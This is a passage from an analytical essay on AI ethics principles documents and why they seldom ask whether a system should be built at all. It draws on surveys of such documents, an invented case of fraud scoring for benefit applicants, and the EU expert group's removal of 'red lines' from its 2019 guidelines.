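# Why AI principles documents rarely ask whether a system should be built

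## AI principles and the question of whether to build

An AI principles document is a published statement, usually without legal force, of the values or rules that an organisation says should guide artificial intelligence (AI). Companies, governments, armed forces, international bodies, professional associations and campaign groups have all issued them. They range from a single page to more than a hundred, and they share many headings, such as fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability. Most concern how to build and use an AI system well, and few include any way to decide that a proposed system should not be built. Possible reasons include who drafts the documents, what the issuers sell, what the drafters were asked to do, and a belief that AI will arrive whatever anyone writes.

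AI principles documents are a recent genre. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) drew on AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, a public catalogue kept by a non-governmental organisation, which then held 167 documents, none older than 2013. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Jessica Fjeld, who led a study of such documents at Harvard, remembered "hearing about a new set of AI principles every other day" in early 2018 (*Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, Berkman Klein Center, 2020).

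*What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of 88 documents, of which public bodies wrote 50, companies 20 and non-governmental organisations 18. Some governments published partly because others had. In its strategy paper, India cited those of the United States, Britain, France, Japan and China as a reason to "take the plunge", and Mexico wrote proudly in its own of joining an "elite club". Few of the texts are binding. Among 13 AI policies, guidelines and regulations that supranational bodies such as the European Union (EU) and UNESCO published between 2018 and August 2025, *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) counts only one regulation, the EU's AI Act.

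### Whether and how

The whether question is whether a system should be built at all. The how question comes after it, and is what properties and safeguards the system should have, given that it will be built. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019) drew this distinction in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, when they read seven prominent statements on AI ethics. They concluded that the statements mostly concerned how to design and implement AI systems properly, and left aside whether anyone should build them.

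A text may also restrict only the building, the deployment or the use of a system. Building runs from the first proposal through data collection, training and testing. Deploying puts the system into service. Using is what people then do with it, sometimes for a purpose the builder never planned. The Partnership on AI, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, commits itself to opposing "the development and use" of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. The Toronto Declaration, which human rights groups including Amnesty International drafted in 2018, is narrower on this point. It says companies should "consider not deploying" a system if the risk of discrimination is too high or nobody can reduce it. A company could follow that advice after it had built the system, spent the money and trained the staff, and a later manager could still deploy it.

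Non-development is a decision not to build a proposed system, and abandonment is a decision to stop building or using one, before or after it goes into service. Both terms come from *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), which treats neither decision as good or bad in itself. Stopping can spare the public a system that does not work or deprive it of one that would have helped.

### A fraud score for benefit applicants

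An invented case illustrates the difference. A city that pays housing benefit wants software that scores every applicant for fraud risk. High-scoring applicants wait for their money while an investigator checks their claims, and everyone else gets paid at once. The city has adopted a standard set of AI principles, and the project team works through them.

The principles of fairness, transparency and human oversight lead to worthwhile measures, all of which presuppose that the city will have the software. Under fairness, the team checks whether the software wrongly flags honest applicants from some ethnic groups, age bands or neighbourhoods more often than others, and retrains it if so. Under transparency, the city tells applicants that software scores them, publishes the factors in the score and gives each flagged person a reason. Under human oversight, an investigator makes the final decision,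 has the time and authority to overrule the score, and hears appeals.

A made-up example shows how much AI principles leave open. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a city for help with rent, and 200 of them are committing fraud. The city's software flags 80% of the fraudsters, which is 160 people, and 10% of the 9,800 honest applicants, which is 980. The city therefore delays payment to 1,140 people, of whom only 14% have done anything wrong. If the software wrongly flags 10% of honest applicants in every ethnic group, it passes a common test of fairness. That test doesn't address whether the city should delay the rent of 980 honest households to catch 160 dishonest ones.

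Someone asking whether to build the system would start with its purpose. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim for a city, but the council may really want to spend less on benefits, and a score that frightens eligible people out of applying would help it do that. That person would also question ranking every applicant as a suspect before anyone has grounds to suspect them.

Measurement is another problem. The software would learn from old cases, and the city's files record only the fraud that investigators looked for and managed to prove. Fraud that nobody looked for is recorded as an honest claim. Some of the recorded "fraud" may be a mistake on a long form, since fraud requires intent and an overpayment does not. Risk tools used in real courts have a similar problem. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) points out that these tools forecast events such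 as a missed appointment, while the legal concern at a bail hearing is narrower and graver: that the defendant will flee the jurisdiction or violently harm someone before trial. Chappidi and Singh list two such measurement problems among the factors behind non-development and abandonment: developers could not measure the target variable, or they lacked ground truth, meaning a reliable record of the right answers. Better fairness testing will not solve the city's problem, because the tests would rely on the same files. The city also could not obtain the exact 2% and 80% figures used above.

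A non-AI method might work. The city could match declared incomes against payroll records, shorten the form, or check applicants at random. Random checks on 1,140 people would catch about 23 fraudsters, far fewer than the 160 the software would catch if its figures hold. But they would also give the city its first unbiased estimate of how much fraud there is, which it needs before it can judge any software.

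The last question is who has the authority to turn the project down. The data scientist who notices the problem with the files can mention it, but the vendor wants to win the contract, and the head of benefits may already have promised the council savings. Unless someone has that authority, doubts about purpose or measurement are noted in the project file but don't stop the project.

The two questions overlap, because a strict enough safeguard can end a project. If the city requires an intelligible reason for every flag and no available model can produce one, the city has nothing to deploy. But the safeguard only ends the project if someone has decided beforehand that failing the test means stopping; otherwise the team adjusts the model and tries again.

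### Four levels

A four-level scale can be used to compare how closely principles documents address whether a system should be built. Each document gets the highest level that any of its provisions reaches. Level 2 depends on an excluded use, or red line, which is a purpose for which the issuer says AI will not or must not be built or used. Level 3 requires a go/no-go decision, in which a named person or body must choose at a set point in the project whether to proceed or stop, and is permitted to stop.

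| Level | What the text contains | What it means for the city's fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Silence on refusing or stopping | Rules for software the city has already chosen to build |
| 1 | A general duty to avoid harm | A reason to worry about the 980 honest households, with no point at which worry must become a decision |
| 2 | A list of excluded uses | A plain no if fraud scoring is on the list, and no guidance if it is missing |
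| 3 | A go/no-go decision with a named decider | A moment at which, say, the head of benefits must approve or reject the project and answer for it |

Some cases are borderline. The Partnership on AI's commitment barely counts as level 2, because it excludes anything that would break certain laws but names no particular purpose. The Toronto Declaration mentions not deploying as an option, but it stays at level 1 because it has no list and assigns the decision to nobody. Axon, an American maker of police weapons and body cameras, set up an AI ethics board, but this falls short of level 3 because the board could only advise. Greene and colleagues report that Axon's chief executive made clear that the board had no veto over the company's plans.

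The scale covers only what is written in the principles, not whether companies follow them. A company that follows a short list of excluded uses may refuse more projects than one with an elaborate approval procedure that has never rejected anything.

### Earlier versions of the question

The question of whether to build a system is much older than AI principles. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist's side of a conversation. What others read into it disturbed him deeply. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that however intelligent machines become, some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans", as quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025). The book distinguishes deciding from choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and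 Human Reason* describes deciding as calculation, which a programmer can eventually write down, while choosing takes judgment, which draws on emotion and other things outside mathematics. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the matters Weizenbaum wanted to keep from computers.

*Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), by the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan, summarizes the book as a three-step argument. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience no language can describe. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of, and empathy for, human problems. Weizenbaum also asked researchers to renounce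 projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects".

Buchanan objected that treating people as anonymous units is sometimes exactly right, as in voting, and that the test of side effects would cover research on energy, transport and almost anything else interesting enough to apply. He objected most to Weizenbaum's defense of refusal. Weizenbaum urged readers to say no when an "inner voice" told them to, and wondered why anyone should have to explain such a decision. Buchanan replied that the public and its legislators cannot make informed decisions about research if scientists give no reasons for halting it or for carrying on. He seems clearly right, because other people cannot check a refusal without stated grounds, and the next project cannot learn from it.

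Weizenbaum did give reasons for objecting to one of his examples, automatic speech recognition. According to the University of St Andrews' *And finally …*, he objected that such a system might cost too much even for a large hospital, that the navy might use it to control ships by voice, and that machines might listen in on telephone calls. The objection about cost no longer holds, since ordinary phones now include speech recognition. The objection about eavesdropping is stronger now, because cheap recognition makes it easier to monitor calls.

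Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people work with computers, did not have a version of the question of whether to build that they could apply to a specific design until 2011. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, Baumer and Silberman (2011) wrote that their concern was "whether the system should be built at all" rather than which features to include, and they proposed three questions. Could an equally viable low-tech or no-tech approach replace the technology? Might the technology do more harm than the situation it is supposed to improve? Does it solve a version of the problem that suits a computer and leave the actual problem unsolved?

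In one of their examples, a proposal would have used temperature sensors to map the warm and cool spots of a garden, and they suggested asking nearby gardeners instead. In another, churchgoers who saw a design for a handheld note-taking device thought it might disturb the "inner stillness" of worship. In a third, a carbon calculator can show that a hybrid car emits less than an ordinary one, while leaving out the disposal of the hybrid's battery and the option of buying a bicycle. This last example applies directly to the city, whose software would replace the question of who is cheating with the easier one of who resembles the people caught before.

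Baumer and Silberman wanted papers to report the designs that researchers had dropped, and why. They did not want their colleagues to stop building, and in a post headed *When the Implication Is Not to Design - Discussion* (2011), Baumer described the aim as mainly to start a conversation. Their questions address Buchanan's complaint, because two people can argue over the answers. But the paper is written for researchers and designers, much as Weizenbaum's book appeals to the individual conscience, and many designers work for someone who can overrule them.

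Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) took up the problem of authority in a session called *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, held in January 2020 at FAT*, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They organised it amid protests by technology workers and calls for moratoria on facial recognition. In their abstract, they asked what practitioners could rely on besides intuition when deciding whether a task is morally acceptable, and how they could defend the decision to superiors. They added that the engineer or student who flags a project typically "gets no say in the matter", because someone higher up decides. The programme on the session's website (ACM FAT*, *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, 2020) allotted 40 minutes to when to refuse and 40 to how, with speakers from Google, Facebook, OpenAI, universities and civil society.

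Four of the five organisers of the conference session worked at Microsoft Research, and the fifth was at the London School of Economics. One of the four, Luke Stark, had already co-written the 2019 critique of ethics statements with Greene and Hoffmann. The session didn't commit their employers to anything, but after 2020 it is hard to argue that the gap in company principles exists because nobody inside these companies had thought of the question. Jatinder Singh of the University of Cambridge was among the speakers, and six years later Chappidi and Singh still found "limited focus on the principle of 'not building'" in research on real AI projects.

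## What surveys of AI principles have counted

The best direct evidence that AI principles documents leave out the question of whether a system should be built comes from a close reading of seven texts. Other researchers have surveyed much larger collections, the largest containing 200 documents, but they counted principles such as fairness and privacy, and none of their main headings is about not building. Their totals still show what the documents contain, and their counting rules show how a clause about refusing to build a system could have gone uncounted.

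### Seven statements, read closely

Greene and colleagues chose seven prominent statements, the oldest from OpenAI in December 2015 and the newest the Toronto Declaration of May 2018. The others came from the Partnership on AI; the academics and practitioners in Montreal who wrote the Montreal Declaration; the Center for Humane Technology, founded by former technology insiders worried about addictive design; FATML, a research community concerned with fairness in machine learning; and Axon, which was announcing its ethics board. Technologists and AI firms make up most of these organisations.

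The method was inductive coding, in which a researcher starts without a checklist, labels passages while reading and then groups the labels into themes. Greene did the first round. For instance, he labeled a passage that cited academic credentials "expertise", and later divided that label into technical and legal expertise. Hoffmann and Stark then reviewed the themes and noted where the statements diverged, and the team recoded in response to some of the divergences. This method doesn't produce rates, but it suits a study of what drafters take for granted, because a careful reader can notice omissions that counting words would not reveal.

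Four of the seven themes concern who does ethics and how. The drafters assume that AI's effects matter to everyone in much the same way and can be measured ("universal concerns, objectively measured"). They leave the judging to technical and, less often, legal specialists ("expert oversight"). The Partnership on AI, for example, lists engagement with experts separately from engagement with other stakeholders, a division that Greene and colleagues sum up as "Experts make AI happen, Other Stakeholders have AI happen to them." The drafters also treat a design as more legitimate when its makers have consulted a wide range of people, even if the consultation could not change it ("stakeholder-driven legitimacy"). Finally, they expect explainable systems to help settle moral questions ("machine translation").

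The remaining themes help explain why the statements leave out the question of whether to build a system. Under "values-driven determinism", the statements treat AI as coming whatever anyone does, yet hold people responsible for giving it the right values. The Partnership's text on jobs, for instance, describes AI as "undoubtedly" disrupting the labour market. If AI's arrival is settled, only its design remains open. "Design as locus of ethical scrutiny" narrows the choice further, because the drafters examine design decisions but not business decisions. The Center for Humane Technology attacked the whole business model of capturing people's attention, but it mostly proposed better design, and the industry had already adopted many of its proposals. That leaves "better building", and under that heading Greene and colleagues report that no statement offers "not building" as an alternative.

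They also noticed that the texts present doing something new as a moral duty, but not doing something as a suggestion, if at all. The Toronto Declaration, among the more critical of the seven texts, follows the same pattern. It asks for special care with the data of marginalised groups at every stage of a product's life, but assumes that someone will collect the data. It addresses refusal in only one sentence, suggesting that companies "should consider not deploying" a system if the risk to people's rights is too high or impossible to mitigate.

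That advice is weak for the situation it describes. A company that has found a rights violation it cannot prevent need only consider holding the product back, and could then release it and still have followed the advice. The mild wording probably doesn't reflect a lack of interest, because one of the drafters, Solon Barocas, less than two years later co-organised the conference session on when not to design, build or deploy.

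The Partnership on AI's tenets, from September 2016, go further than the Toronto Declaration in one respect, because their pledge on international conventions and human rights covers the development of systems as well as their use. This is the only red line in the tenets, and it is hard to apply to an ordinary project. For example, the city's fraud score would delay the rent of 980 honest households, but lawyers could argue for years over whether that violates a human right.

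The finding that no statement offers "not building" as an option is slightly too strong, since a promise to oppose the development of certain systems is a promise not to build them. The finding does hold for every system that breaks no convention and violates no right, and those are the systems where a statement of principles could add something to existing rules.

The Montreal Declaration came closer to asking whether a system should be built than its principles suggest. Alongside the principles, it asked readers questions, including whether an autonomous machine should be able to run an abattoir or kill an animal, to which they could answer no. But the principles recast the debate as one about the good that AI should do, such as eliminating discrimination. Similarly, a question about wealth and power gathering in a small number of AI companies was followed by a principle about developing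 AI that promotes justice.

### The larger surveys

Four surveys counted principles across bigger collections. Jobin and colleagues covered 84 documents, and Corrêa and colleagues covered 200. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compared 21 well-known guidelines. *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard study led by Fjeld, covered 36 documents, and this report takes its results from Corrêa and colleagues' summary.

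| Survey | Documents | Most common headings | Nearest heading to not building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68) | "Goals/Purposes/Intentions" and "Monitoring/Precaution" |
| Hagendorff | 21 | Privacy, accountability and fairness (17 each) | Human oversight, control and auditing (12) |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Fairness (all), privacy and accountability (97% each) | Human control of technology (69%) |
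| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Transparency (the most cited), reliability and safety (78%) | Legally binding rules, including prohibitions (4.5%) |

Jobin and colleagues describe their search in the most detail. They went through four web pages that link to AI principles documents, ran six Google searches and screened the results up to the 200th, then followed up the references in the documents they found. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, producing 3,457 tags, and two researchers sorted the tags into themes. A passage about refusing to build a system would probably have been tagged, but the final list has no theme for refusal. The tag would have ended up under something like non-maleficence (the duty to do no harm), precaution or a project's goals, and readers can't separate it out from the published totals.

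Their summary of what the documents advise about harm is more revealing than the totals. Most of the documents mention that people can use AI for good or bad ends, or imply that some damage may be unavoidable. In such cases, they advise assessing the risks, reducing them, and making clear who is liable. The summary doesn't list the option of not going ahead, although unavoidable damage is one of the clearest reasons to choose it. The summary describes the documents in general, and a few may well differ.

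Hagendorff checked each guideline for 22 issues, none of which was the option of not building a system. He marked an issue as present only if the guideline discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph, with an exception for very short texts. Even if he had included not building as an issue, a single sentence like the Toronto Declaration's would not have counted in a longer document.

His list of what the guidelines omit, which runs from machine consciousness to industry-funded research, does not include the option of not building a system. The closest item is that none of the 21 guidelines deals in detail with where algorithmic decisions are better or worse than human ones. Nobody can sensibly decide whether to build the city's fraud score without comparing it with the investigators who would otherwise do the work. But near the end of the paper he advises people who work on AI to consider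 "completely refraining" from tasks they think unethical. He evidently thought of refusal as a matter for the individual conscience, much as Weizenbaum had.

Hagendorff also observed that the most frequent issues are those that engineers have fixed technically or could. Corrêa and colleagues suspect that transparency is popular for a similar reason, since researchers have at least some idea of how to start on it. The question of whether to build a system has no technical fix, which may be part of the reason it is missing from the documents, whoever wrote them.

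Fjeld and colleagues grouped their findings into eight themes: fairness, privacy, accountability, transparency, safety, professional responsibility, human control and human values. None of these is about not building a system, although each includes several narrower principles. The selection rules may matter more than the themes. Fjeld and colleagues excluded documents about a single application, such as facial recognition, and Hagendorff likewise excluded texts that focused on specific aspects of AI ethics. Calls to stop building something usually name it, so these rules remove some of the texts most likely to oppose building a system and make the field look more uniform than it is.

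The largest survey could leave out an idea because few documents contained it. Corrêa and colleagues started with a list of principles from earlier studies and added a new one only if it appeared more than ten times and did not fit an existing category. A principle of not building that appeared in eight of the 200 documents would have had no heading of its own. They also used the label "normative" for documents about what AI "should, or should not, be used/developed for". That label covers 96% of the collection and does not separate "should" from "should not".

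The surveys come closest to a relevant number when they count legally binding rules. Only nine documents (4.5%) propose such rules, "like mandatory requirements and prohibitions", so at most nine propose a legally binding ban on anything. Even among government documents, the share with binding rules was 18.7%. The figure does not cover voluntary refusals. A company that promises never to build a certain kind of product is not proposing a law, and the coding would not distinguish its promise from a promise to be fair.

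These totals therefore don't show how often AI principles documents raise the option of not building a system. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* is more recent, but it covers 13 supranational texts, so even a perfect count of them would not show how often documents from companies, armed forces or campaign groups do so.

### Toolkits

Principles are short, and their issuers might have left the decision about whether to build a system to more practical documents. The most likely of these is an AI ethics toolkit, a checklist, worksheet, set of cards or piece of software that helps people apply principles at work. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) searched for toolkits in May and June 2021, found 57 candidates and analysed 27, which they picked for variety. Technology companies made or helped make 16 of these.

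The researchers examined four things in each toolkit: how it describes ethics, what it contains about users and others with a stake in the system, what work it requires, and how it deals with the organisation where that work happens. They did not check whether it includes a way to reject a project, so this study has no count of that either. They found that most of the work is technical and falls to developers and data scientists. Eleven of the toolkits are open-source code.

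Wong and colleagues call many of the toolkits "solutionist", meaning that their makers present ethical problems as solvable with the right tool or process. According to one tool's documentation, it will "evaluate the current model as fair" if all the fairness metrics are fair. The city's fraud score could pass that test for the same reason it passed the test of equal error rates. Other toolkits add a discussion or an exercise but leave the rest of the development process unchanged.

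A set of cards from the design firm IDEO comes closest to providing a way to stop a project. The cards invite anyone on a team to raise a "Pause flag", at any stage, over an idea or feature that seems not to put people first. This is better in one way than the Toronto Declaration's sentence, because a team can pause over a concept before it has built anything. But somebody must then decide whether to resume, and the toolkits mostly don't specify who has that power. A guide from integrate.ai gives executives the job of settling stalemates. Only one of the 27 toolkits, Design Ethically, has resources to help employees organise, so an employee who raises the flag against a project that a senior manager wants has little support beyond the card.

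Wong and colleagues caution that their sample may not be representative and may have missed toolkits from non-profits, civil society and government agencies. If commercial interest explains why toolkits leave out the option of not building a system, toolkits from these groups would be the most likely to include it.

### How much of "rarely" is measured

None of the surveys covered here measured how often AI principles documents consider not building a system. The judgement that they rarely do comes from people who read a few texts closely, with some indirect support from larger collections.

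Seven texts can establish little. Suppose Greene and colleagues had drawn their statements at random, and a third of all AI principles documents offered not building as an option. The chance that all seven would lack it is two-thirds to the seventh power, or about 6%, which is unlikely but not astonishing. Finding none in 84 documents would be much stronger evidence. If only 5% of documents had the option, the chance that all 84 would lack it is about 1%. The collection that Jobin and colleagues assembled is thus large enough to give a useful answer, if someone recoded it for whether each document offers not building as an option.

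The researchers chose the seven statements for their prominence, and most prominent texts came from bodies close to the industry. The sample also excludes Google's principles, which came out on 7 June 2018, about three weeks after it closed.

The studies are also not independent of one another. Five of the seven issuers in the close reading have documents among the 84 reviewed by Jobin and colleagues, and four have documents among Hagendorff's 21. When several surveys agree, it is partly because they cover the same texts.

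Age and language limit the evidence further. The documents in the largest survey date from 2014 to 2022, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*. Of the 200 documents, 129 come from 2017 to 2019. The researchers could include only documents in languages they read. China accounts for 5.5% of the collection and India for 0.5%. Corrêa and colleagues attribute these low shares partly to the language barrier and not to a lack of debate in those countries.

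Even so, the indirect evidence agrees with the close reading. Documents that accept some harm as unavoidable recommend mitigation and liability, and prominent guidelines don't compare a system with the people it would replace. General statements of principle from the late 2010s probably do rarely ask whether a system should be built. These surveys don't show whether the same is true of newer documents or texts about a single application.

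### What each explanation predicts

Comparing kinds of issuer could explain the omission, which counting alone would not. Each explanation for why the documents rarely ask whether a system should be built implies either that kinds of issuer differ in how often they ask this or that they do not. The surveys already show that who issues a document affects what is in it. Jobin and colleagues found that private-sector documents refer to discrimination much less than to fairness or unwanted bias. The private sector also proposes most of the technical solutions for transparency, while most calls for audits come from data protection offices and non-profits. In the collection of Corrêa and colleagues, the leading principle is transparency for governments, reliability for companies, and fairness for campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations.

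If industry authorship is the cause, campaign groups' texts should discuss not building a system more often than companies' texts do, because campaigners have no product to protect. The close reading gives this some support, since the only text that mentions not deploying a system is the Toronto Declaration, which human rights groups drafted. But the declaration mentions only deployment, while the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded, opposed developing some systems. These two conflicting texts are not enough to show whether industry authorship is the cause.

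Drafting by consensus could also explain why documents rarely ask whether a system should be built, even when the committee has no industry members. A committee keeps what all its members can accept, and one member can easily block "do not build this." If so, texts by single authors should raise the question more often. Weizenbaum's book fits this prediction, but the surveys can hardly test it. Jobin and colleagues excluded documents by individual authors, and 132 of the 200 documents in the largest survey name no authors. A fair test would also need to compare authors with similar interests, because people who write alone often have no product to sell or superior to satisfy.

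The explanation from mandates is that a body's documents reflect what it has the power to do. A committee that a minister has asked for principles of responsible AI has no project to reject and hasn't been asked to reject one. A regulator, a research funder or a purchasing department does turn proposals down, so if the explanation is right, its documents should include grounds and a procedure for doing so. The seven statements are a poor test, because the researchers describe most of the issuers as bodies convened to circulate and promote principles. Axon's ethics board, which had no veto, is an extreme case. A better test would compare bodies that can refuse a system with bodies that can only advise, within the same government or company if possible.

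If issuers share an assumption that AI will be built anyway, documents of every kind should omit the question of whether a system should be built. That includes documents from campaigners as well as companies, single authors as well as committees, and bodies that have the power to refuse. Greene and colleagues found determinism in statements from such different issuers, as this explanation predicts. It is also the easiest of the four explanations to refute, though one exceptional document would not be enough. If any whole class of issuer regularly includes the question, the assumption cannot be as widely shared as the explanation requires.

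## How drafting committees and industry members shape the text

The European Union's ethics guidelines for AI offer the best test of two of these explanations, industry authorship and drafting by consensus, because several drafters later talked about the process. In 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The Commission wanted two main documents from the group in the first year, ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment.

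The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published a first version, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), on 18 December 2018. More than 500 comments had come in by 1 February, according to the European Commission's consultation web page, *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The group presented the final version on 8 April 2019 (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019).

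### Who sat on the committee

Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* counts 23 members of the group from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 from industry including lobbying associations. It counts only four experts in ethics. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented European universities in the group, showed a similar breakdown in slides for the European Parliament: 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society.

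The member list in the December draft gives a somewhat lower figure for industry. Of its 51 names, 18 appear with a company, an investment firm or a consultancy, and five with a business association, which makes 23 industry members if the associations are included. By this count or the higher one, industry held between 44% and half of the seats, more than any other interest.

A member's affiliation is only a rough guide to what they wanted. Jaan Tallinn is listed under an investment firm, but he is better known for funding research on the dangers of AI. One of the two people who drafted the red lines worked for Zalando, an online fashion retailer.

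### The red lines

According to Metzinger, the group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms at Zalando, to define uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, they produced a list that, Klöver and Fanta report, included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as in China, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. The ban on weapons research would have applied before anyone had built a weapon, and very few AI principles documents include a restriction that early.

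Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document, Metzinger says, and they succeeded. Ursula Pachl, who sat in the group for the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave a similar account. She held Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl most responsible. Bonefeld-Dahl heads DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. She declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta but replied in *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, an article that the Dukakis Institute reposted. In that article she disputed the tilt towards industry, calling the group's work balanced and saying it had to avoid misuse of AI without stopping European innovation, but she did not dispute that the term had been deleted.

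Metzinger and Pachl were both on the losing side, so their account deserves some caution, but the dates support part of it. The December draft listed "critical concerns" and no longer included "red lines" or "non-negotiable", so the group had dropped those terms before the public could comment. Microsoft, which had no seat of its own, praised the group during the consultation for calling these uses "concerns" rather than red lines. That comment shows what a large company preferred, but it came too late to have caused the deletion.

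In an interview two years later, *Geist aus der Flasche* (Forschung & Lehre, 2021), Metzinger still blamed business representatives above all for stifling more serious approaches to ethics. But he also said they had a good argument that if Europe sets high standards, research, investors and good scientists may move to countries with lower ones. A member who sincerely believed this could vote the same way as a lobbyist.

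### From the December draft to the April text

Losing the words "red lines" would matter little if the bans had survived under another name. The two versions differ in both directions.

| Subject | December 2018 draft | April 2019 text |
|---|---|---|
| Government scoring, in the chapter on rights | Citizens should "never be subject to systematic scoring by government" | Sentence gone; a general duty to safeguard citizens' rights |
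| Citizen scoring, as a critical concern | Transparency and an opt-out for scoring in a limited domain | Scoring only with a clear justification, and only if proportionate and fair |
| Autonomous weapons | Support for the European Parliament's 2018 resolution | The same support |
| Long-term risks | A subsection with long footnotes on artificial consciousness and self-improving AI | A short paragraph, with a footnote recording disagreement |
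| Conflicts between principles | Communicate and document the trade-offs | The same, and do not proceed "in that form" if no trade-off is ethically acceptable |

The sentence on government scoring was the draft's only flat ban, and it would have clearly ruled out the city's fraud score. Industry pressure may have led to its removal, but the draft also contradicted itself. A few pages later it said that scoring already happens in school systems and driving licences, and it called only for transparency and a way to opt out. Read literally, the ban would have covered marks in every state school. An editor who noticed this had to change one of the passages, whatever DigitalEurope wanted. The opt-out wouldn't have helped the city either, because fraudsters would be the first to use it.

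The April addition about trade-offs is the closest either version comes to a decision not to build. It applies to the development, deployment and use of any system, including ones nobody in the group had thought of. In his slides, directly under his complaint that no non-negotiable red lines remained, Metzinger acknowledged that there can be situations without any ethically acceptable trade-off.

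In practice the clause is easy to satisfy. Because it only rules out proceeding "in that form", the team can adjust the system and try again, and the people who want the system judge whether a trade-off is acceptable. The city's head of benefits could write that delaying honest households' rent is an acceptable trade-off for catching fraudsters, document the decision as the guidelines require, and continue. The group also called for assessing effects on fundamental rights before development starts. The April text therefore includes an early assessment and a ground for stopping, but in separate places, and it gives no one the authority to act on both.

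On the four-level scale, the December draft reaches level 2 because of one sentence, and the April text drops to level 1. The passage on weapons is borderline in both. *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, an article in Tagesspiegel Background by Metzinger and fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh, describes the Parliament's resolution, passed by 566 votes to 47, as a call for talks on a binding international ban. The group supported that effort but did not tell any reader not to build such a weapon.

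On balance, the April text is weaker, because a ban is easier to enforce than a duty to notice that one's own project is unacceptable. The revision is not quite the simple retreat that the scale makes it seem, though. The deleted sentence would have helped with the fraud score, but the new one might help with a system that no list foresaw.

### Objections from outside industry

Academics reportedly pressed for cuts to the passage on long-term risks, as Metzinger accuses companies of doing. Klöver and Fanta report, without naming a source, that Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, threatened to withdraw from the group if these concerns stayed in. The December draft had already described the subsection as "highly controversial" among members. It covered artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and AI that improves itself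 without supervision, and one footnote warned that conscious machines might suffer on a large scale.

Klöver and Fanta overstate the change when they write that the section disappeared completely. They quote a surviving footnote, which records that some members considered such things long-term risks and many others thought them unrealistic. That reads like an ordinary disagreement among scholars over how far to speculate. Both sides had their own work in the draft. Its five ethical principles came from a project whose report lists Floridi as first author, and its passage on humanlike robots cited a paper Metzinger co-wrote. Olle Häggström, who helped Metzinger with wording near the end of the process, says none of that wording reached the final version.

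Klöver and Fanta point out that Floridi had recently been willing to advise Google on its ethics board. This is a reason to ask about influence, but it doesn't show that Google cared about a footnote on machine consciousness. Klöver and Fanta also don't report that either academic opposed red lines on present-day uses such as citizen scoring.

Autonomous weapons divided members for another reason. Metzinger told Forschung & Lehre that many wanted restrictions, while others preferred to leave the matter to national governments. He saw the eventual omission of weapons from the EU's draft law as a success for the arms lobby. But the EU treaties leave national security to member states, so a group member with no ties to the arms industry could also have thought the subject was outside the group's job.

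### The same members, three months later

On 26 June 2019 the group published its second document, the policy and investment recommendations, which called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals. ALLAI, an organisation that Dignum co-founded, summarised the document in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The summary lists that ban first among the most eye-catching of more than a hundred recommendations, and a call to "define red lines" fourth. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reported that the group had also spoken out against mass surveillance and lethal weapons.

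The number of industry seats doesn't easily explain the April text, because the same group, with the same kind of membership, produced a ban three months after failing to produce one. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, the two members on opposite sides of the dispute, were jointly responsible for drafting the recommendations.

In the guidelines, the group told developers, deployers and users how to achieve trustworthy AI, and it expressly left questions of regulation to the recommendations. In the recommendations, it advised the Commission and national governments, and governments can impose bans. A company's representative may also find it easier to accept a ban on scoring by the state than a list that the company's own customers might hold against its products. The difference between the documents fits an explanation based on their mandates better than one based on who wrote them.

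Publicity may have contributed. In April, Metzinger had called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in an opinion article excerpted as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, and members may have wanted to answer him. The call to define red lines also left others to define them. Access Now's *European Union*, a statement by a digital rights organisation with a member in the group, welcomed the scoring ban but criticised the recommendations for still aiming mainly to get as much AI into use as possible, as soon as possible.

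### How one objection can remove a clause

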